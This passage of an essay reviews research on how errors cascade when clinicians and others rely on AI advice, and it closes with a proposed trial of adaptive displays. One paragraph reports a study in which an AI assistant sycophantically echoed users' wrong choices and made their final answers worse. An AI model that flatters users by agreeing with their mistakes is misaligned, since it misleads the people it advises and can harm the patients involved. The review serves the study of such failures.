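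| Across people | Shared advice produces the same mistake in several people | A colleague who has seen the same screen agrees with her, and she takes this as independent confirmation. |

An adaptive display could help by preventing the first error or by stopping it from spreading. A count of errors does not show which of these happened.

### Fewer errors or weaker cascades

Suppose a doctor makes five decisions about each patient. She is wrong 10% of the time on the first decision and after any right decision, but 30% of the time straight after an error. If e is her chance of error on one decision, her chance of error on the next is:

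next e = 0.10 × (1 − e) + 0.30 × e

Over the five decisions, her chance of error rises from 0.100 to 0.120, 0.124 and then about 0.125 for the last two. These chances add up to 0.594 expected errors per patient. The table compares this with two possible improvements.

| | Error rate after a right decision | Error rate after an error | Expected errors per patient | Patients with two or more errors |
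|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 30% | 0.594 | 14.0% |
| No carry-over | 10% | 10% | 0.500 | 8.1% |
| Half the base rate, same carry-over | 5% | 30% | 0.311 | 6.5% |

Halving the base rate prevents almost half of all errors, and fewer patients suffer several errors. But once the doctor has made an error, she is as likely to make another as she was before the rate was halved. Removing the carry-over stops cascades but prevents far fewer errors. If all errors are equally harmful, a hospital should choose the display that halves the base rate, though the lower total would not show that the display weakened cascades.

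Comparing error rates after right and wrong decisions is better, but it can also mislead. Suppose a doctor is wrong 30% of the time on the hardest third of patients and never wrong on the rest. Her overall error rate is 10%, but her error rate after an error on the same patient is 30%, because an error means the patient is one of the hard ones. The figures look like a cascade, although no error caused another. To rule this out, researchers have to randomly assign which patients start with an error.

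### A wrong first judgement

Within a case, cascading errors begin with a wrong judgement, and an experiment with nurses shows how strongly an AI can cause one. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 as *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. TDAI, a data institute at the researchers' university, describes it in its *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) as one of the largest experiments with human participants in this field.

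Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patients and rated their concern about each from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's percentage for the chance of an emergency, the AI's notes on relevant data, both or neither. Accurate ratings would be high for patients who needed emergency care and low for the others.

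*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that, compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

The score can fall by more than 100% because it measures how well people separated emergencies from other cases. Without AI, suppose average concern is 7 for emergencies and 3 for other cases. A 100% fall would close that 4-point gap, and a 120% fall would reverse it, so participants would be more concerned about stable patients than about those in danger.

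Adding the notes to the percentage did not significantly change the results, even when the data they highlighted did not support the prediction. The percentage appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said it "swept everything else away". Notes without a percentage had a similar but weaker effect. This is a problem for any adaptive display that adds an explanation beside the original figure when a case is doubtful. Removing or delaying the figure might help more, though the experiment did not test that.

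The AI's misleading predictions made nurses fail on some cases that they handled easily without it. Further analyses suggest that participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong. The researchers conclude that good AI performance and brief training are not enough to make such systems safe, although their experiment compared displays and did not vary the amount of training.

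Participants in this experiment rated each patient only once, so the experiment measures the size of the first error but not its later effects. On a ward, a nurse who wrongly rates a patient as stable may check on him less often and miss signs that would have revealed the mistake. This is plausible, but the results do not show how often it would happen.

A user's own mistake can also start the cascade through sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its user. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) reports an experiment in which people ranked items by their value for survival, consulted an AI assistant and then gave a final ranking. When the assistant's advice repeated more of a person's wrong choices, both the advice and the final ranking were worse. A lesson in AI literacy had no significant effect on final accuracy.

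These results are correlations, so people whose mistakes were more tempting or harder to correct might have ended with worse rankings whatever the assistant did. The possible loop still matters for design because having the human answer first is a common protection against overreliance. This order protects a doctor less if the AI reads her first answer and then agrees with it. A hospital could keep the order and avoid the loop by having the AI form its advice before it receives her diagnosis.

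### After the AI has been wrong

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied the across-case route with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't know the answers and had only the AI's confidence to go on.

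The AI's confidence was a very good guide for most of the game. On ordinary questions, the AI was right 70% of the time. All its answers with confidence above 55% were right, and all those below 45% were wrong. Someone who used the confidence figures as well as possible would judge about 91% of the answers correctly.

A control group saw only ordinary questions. A second group saw ten ordinary questions, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more ordinary questions. The control group bet 7 cents on average and judged 89% of answers correctly, while the second group bet 5 cents and judged 78% correctly. After question 15, the control group earned 5.2 cents per question and the second group 4.0. A third group, which saw five right answers with low confidence, earned 4.2.

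Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors seen | Winnings afterwards | Answers judged correctly up to question 40 | Answers judged correctly after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.07 | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | $1.88 | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | $1.93 | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | $1.58 | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | $1.47 | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | $1.18 | 72% | 84% |

The extra wrong judgements are evidence of an across-case cascade, because people made them after the AI's confidence had become reliable again. Their judgement mostly improved towards the end, but their bets stayed low. After five errors, for example, the average bet was 5.4 cents up to question 40 and 5.3 cents afterwards. The table shows a smaller loss of accuracy after five errors than the 78% reported for the first comparison, perhaps because the 78% figure includes questions closer to the errors.

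Some of this loss of trust was reasonable. People who had just seen five confident errors in a row could not know that the figures were reliable again. A display that pushed them to trust the AI immediately would have been right in this game, where the experimenters had fixed the pattern in advance, but it could be dangerous with a model that was still failing.

The kind of error may matter as well as the number of errors. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had classified. For most participants, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image as a threat, in either a military or a social media setting. Trust averaged 2.72 out of 5 when a severe error came last and 3.35 when a minor error came last. Pairwise differences were significant only in the military setting.

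Participants rated their trust once, after the final image, so those who saw the error at the start had seen 13 right answers since, while those who saw it at the end had seen none. The result shows that a severe recent error lowers trust, but not how long the effect lasts. Freel and colleagues did not measure whether people then made worse decisions. They warn that a designer could raise trust by arranging for a session to end on a good result.

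Participants in both experiments could tell when the AI was wrong. In a hospital, the outcome may arrive hours later, after several decisions and advice from more than one system, and the doctor has to work out which decision or advice was at fault. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this problem with a naval strategy game. The 26 players divided five aircraft between attack and defence, with one AI advising on attack and another on defence. They made a new decision every minute for up to seven minutes. They could follow the damage to both sides during play but saw their final score only at the end.

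The timing of the defence affected scores most. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, contrary to the defence AI's recommendation. After a bad game, many players who had attacked early switched to attacking later but left their defence unchanged. They were much less likely to make this switch after a good game. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as misplaced blame, because players changed a decision that had little to do with the loss.

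A doctor could make the same mistake. If her patient gets worse overnight, she may blame the AI that read the scan when the real cause was a drug dose that another system suggested. That one mistake would lead her to reject good advice about scans and keep accepting bad advice about doses.

The evidence for misplaced blame is indirect because Parakh and Feigh inferred it from players' moves and did not analyse the players' explanations. The difficulty also changed from game to game, so some players may have changed tactics because the next game looked different. Half the players saw confidence scores with the advice, but the analysis combined both halves, so it cannot show whether the scores helped. For future work, Parakh and Feigh suggest displays that highlight what each decision contributed to the result, and feedback that adapts to the player.

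### Several people, one mistake

A second opinion is useful because two people seldom make the same mistake by chance. Suppose three doctors decide by majority vote and each is wrong about 10% of patients. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 2.8% of the time. If all their errors come from following the same wrong advice, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, so the vote gives false reassurance without reducing errors.

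Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, looked for this effect in a virtual-reality task. Seventeen people watched the ground from a simulated drone and classified objects as targets or non-targets, while a coloured marker showed the AI's classification. Of the two AIs used, one was faster but less accurate. The researchers then combined the individual responses to simulate teams.

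| When the AI was wrong | Fast, less accurate AI | Slow, more accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual accuracy | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Accuracy of simulated teams of eight | 74.1% | 100% |

Baker and colleagues conclude that the fast AI made people comply instantly, so their errors were highly correlated and larger teams could not correct them. The slow AI gave people time to form their own view, so their errors were more varied.

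The team figures are not enough to establish this. Eight people who were each right 50.2% of the time would do no better than about 50% in a simple majority vote, even if their errors were independent. Eight independent people with 61.1% accuracy would reach about 73%, not 100%. The simulation weighted responses by speed, which probably accounts for part of the difference. It also used people who had worked alone, so nobody could persuade a colleague or notice that the whole team was making the same mistake. Because the AIs differed in both speed and accuracy, the experiment cannot show that speed was the cause.

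Colleagues can also pass an error from one to the next. *Beliefs in Decision-Making Cascades* (Seo, Raman and colleagues, 2018) analyses a mathematical model in which each person combines a private observation with the decisions of everyone before her. It also describes earlier work on herding, in which people rationally ignore their own evidence. Suppose two diagnoses are equally likely at first and each doctor's examination points to the right one 70% of the time. If two doctors have independently chosen "embolism" and the third doctor's examination points to the other diagnosis, her finding cancels only one of theirs. The chance of an embolism is still 70%, so she should agree with them. The fourth doctor then sees three matching opinions, although the third adds no new evidence.

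In Seo and colleagues' model, private observations can be arbitrarily strong, so somebody can always break a chain of errors. In a hospital, a clear scan could do this. The model also shows that when two people decide in turn, the pair can do better if the first overweights rare possibilities and the second underweights them. The best adviser in a sequence is therefore not always the one who would do best alone. This result concerns idealised decision-makers and does not show how a hospital should set its displays.

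### The argument for adaptation

The case that adaptive displays reduce cascades depends on five premises:

1. Users misjudge when to rely on the AI.
2. The system detects this before the error spreads.
3. The changed display corrects the misjudgement.
4. The correction does not create new errors.
5. Fewer or weaker first errors then lead to fewer later ones.

There is strong evidence that clinicians misjudge when to rely on AI, though some rely on it too much and others too little. The nurses followed misleading predictions, while the dermatologists described earlier rejected most of the good advice they needed.

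Detection is much less certain. Srinivasan and Thomason's methods for inferring trust were poor at finding its high and low points, and Okamura and Yamada's system warned users only after a second wrong choice. A system that responds to the AI's own confidence can act before the doctor decides, but it will miss the AI's confident errors, the kind that damaged later judgement in the betting game. Ohio State's researchers want machines to show how they are mismatched to the world, even when they cannot detect the mismatch themselves. A confidence figure cannot do this, but a display of the raw readings might, if nothing more prominent distracts from them.

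Not all display changes correct the problem. Trust-adaptive explanations and pauses reduced reliance errors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, whereas the notes in the nurse study made almost no difference. Better self-knowledge may not be enough either. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed five public studies with 1,074 participants to see how well people perform when AI advice becomes unreliable. In one study, a tutorial on logical reasoning made people's self-assessments more accurate, so it would have looked successful if only calibration had been measured, but their performance with unreliable advice stayed about the same.

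Corrections may well have side effects. In Liu's reanalysis of a study on art, people who kept more of their accuracy when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. Some may have been resisting all advice. A display that encourages such resistance would stop errors that come from the AI but cause others that the AI could have prevented. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) make a similar point in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, a taxonomy of how failures spread from the division of work through interaction and feedback to long-term adoption. For instance, detailed explanations can burden users until they stop checking the advice and accept it. The taxonomy organises earlier findings but does not measure how often one failure leads to another.

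An adaptive display can also cause errors through delay, as in the transfusion example, or by changing what a familiar screen means.

The last premise follows partly from arithmetic. If a display halves the base rate in the five-decision example, the error rate after an error would have to rise from 30% to about 87% before the total returned to 0.594. Preventing first errors is therefore likely to reduce later ones, even if the display does not reduce the carry-over.

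Improving the AI's advice for everyone may be a simpler way to reduce cascades than adapting the display to each user. Some evidence comes from *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), in which people worked with an AI over several rounds to narrow down possible answers. The AI's designers could limit two kinds of error: harming a person's correct judgement, and failing to recover a right answer that the person had missed. With a stricter limit on the second kind, people recovered right answers more often. The researchers did this without modelling each person's behaviour or trust.

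It is harder to assess whether adaptation makes first errors "weaker". A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis with some doubt may reconsider it sooner than one who feels certain, as the pilots did when the icing system's confidence fell. But a display might remove the obvious errors and leave the convincing ones, which people may be slower to correct. There would then be fewer errors, but the average one would do more damage.

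The premises also have to hold at the same time, and each imperfect step shrinks the benefit. Suppose that all the doctor's first errors come from following wrong advice, the system detects half of these cases early enough to act, and changing the display prevents the error in a fifth of the cases detected. The system then prevents one first error in ten, so her base rate falls from 10% to 9%. If the error rate after an error stays at 30%, expected errors fall from 0.594 to 0.539 per patient. That reduction could be worthwhile in a large hospital if the display caused few new errors, but it would be very hard to detect in a small experiment. A trial that counted total errors would need about 3,700 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

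No published trial appears to have compared how far errors spread with adaptive and fixed displays. The experiments above either study cascades with fixed displays or measure errors and reliance with adaptive ones. The claim that adaptation stops one error from leading to others is therefore inferred from separate findings.

### A trial that would decide it

A direct test should use simulated patients, because researchers cannot plant errors in real treatment. Each patient would need several linked decisions, such as a diagnosis, a test, a treatment and a response to the result. The participants should be clinicians who make these decisions in their own work.

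To measure the within-case route, the researchers could have each clinician take over patients from a fictional colleague who has already made the first decision. That decision would be wrong for a randomly chosen half of the patients and right for the rest. The clinician would then continue with either a fixed or an adaptive display. Because chance determines which patients start with an error, this design separates a cascade from a run of mistakes on a hard patient. It also excludes any effect the display might have on the first error. The table shows invented results for the next decision.

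| Display | Errors after a right start | Errors after a wrong start | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Adaptive, if it only prevents errors | 5% | 25% | 20 points |
| Adaptive, if it weakens the cascade | 10% | 20% | 10 points |

Detecting a drop in carry-over from 20 points to 10 would take about 430 patients in each of the four groups, or roughly 1,700 in all. The trial would need more than that because decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar. A separate part of the trial, in which clinicians make the first decision themselves, would show whether the display also prevents initial errors.

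The researchers should add a third display that changes as often as the adaptive one but bases its changes on another clinician's record. If it works as well as the adaptive one, the benefit comes from variety or extra pauses, and the hospital does not need to track each clinician's trust and habits. Adding it would raise the total to about 2,600 patients.

To study the across-case route, clinicians would work through a long series of patients in which the AI gives a few confidently wrong answers at a fixed point and then recovers. Liu's measure of resilience could summarise how the clinicians perform afterwards. It divides performance in each later period by performance before the errors, averages how far these ratios fall below 1, and subtracts that average from 1. If a doctor was right 80% of the time before the errors and then 60%, 70%, 76% and 80% of the time in four later periods, the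 shortfalls are 0.25, 0.125, 0.05 and 0, and the doctor's score is 0.89. Another doctor who fell from 80% to 60% and stayed there would score 0.75, although both had the same lowest accuracy.

The researchers would also have to count how often each doctor followed good advice, since a doctor who always ignored the AI might score close to 1. They should wait before telling some participants the outcomes, as happens at work, to see whether the display helps those participants identify which decision led to a bad one.

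For errors to spread across people, two or more clinicians must judge the same patient. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong for about 1% of patients. If both are wrong for 6% of patients, most of their shared errors have a common cause. The trial could compare pairs who see the same advice with pairs in which one clinician decides before seeing any. An adaptive display might lead to more shared errors than a fixed one, for example if it gave both clinicians the same misleading explanation at the same moment.
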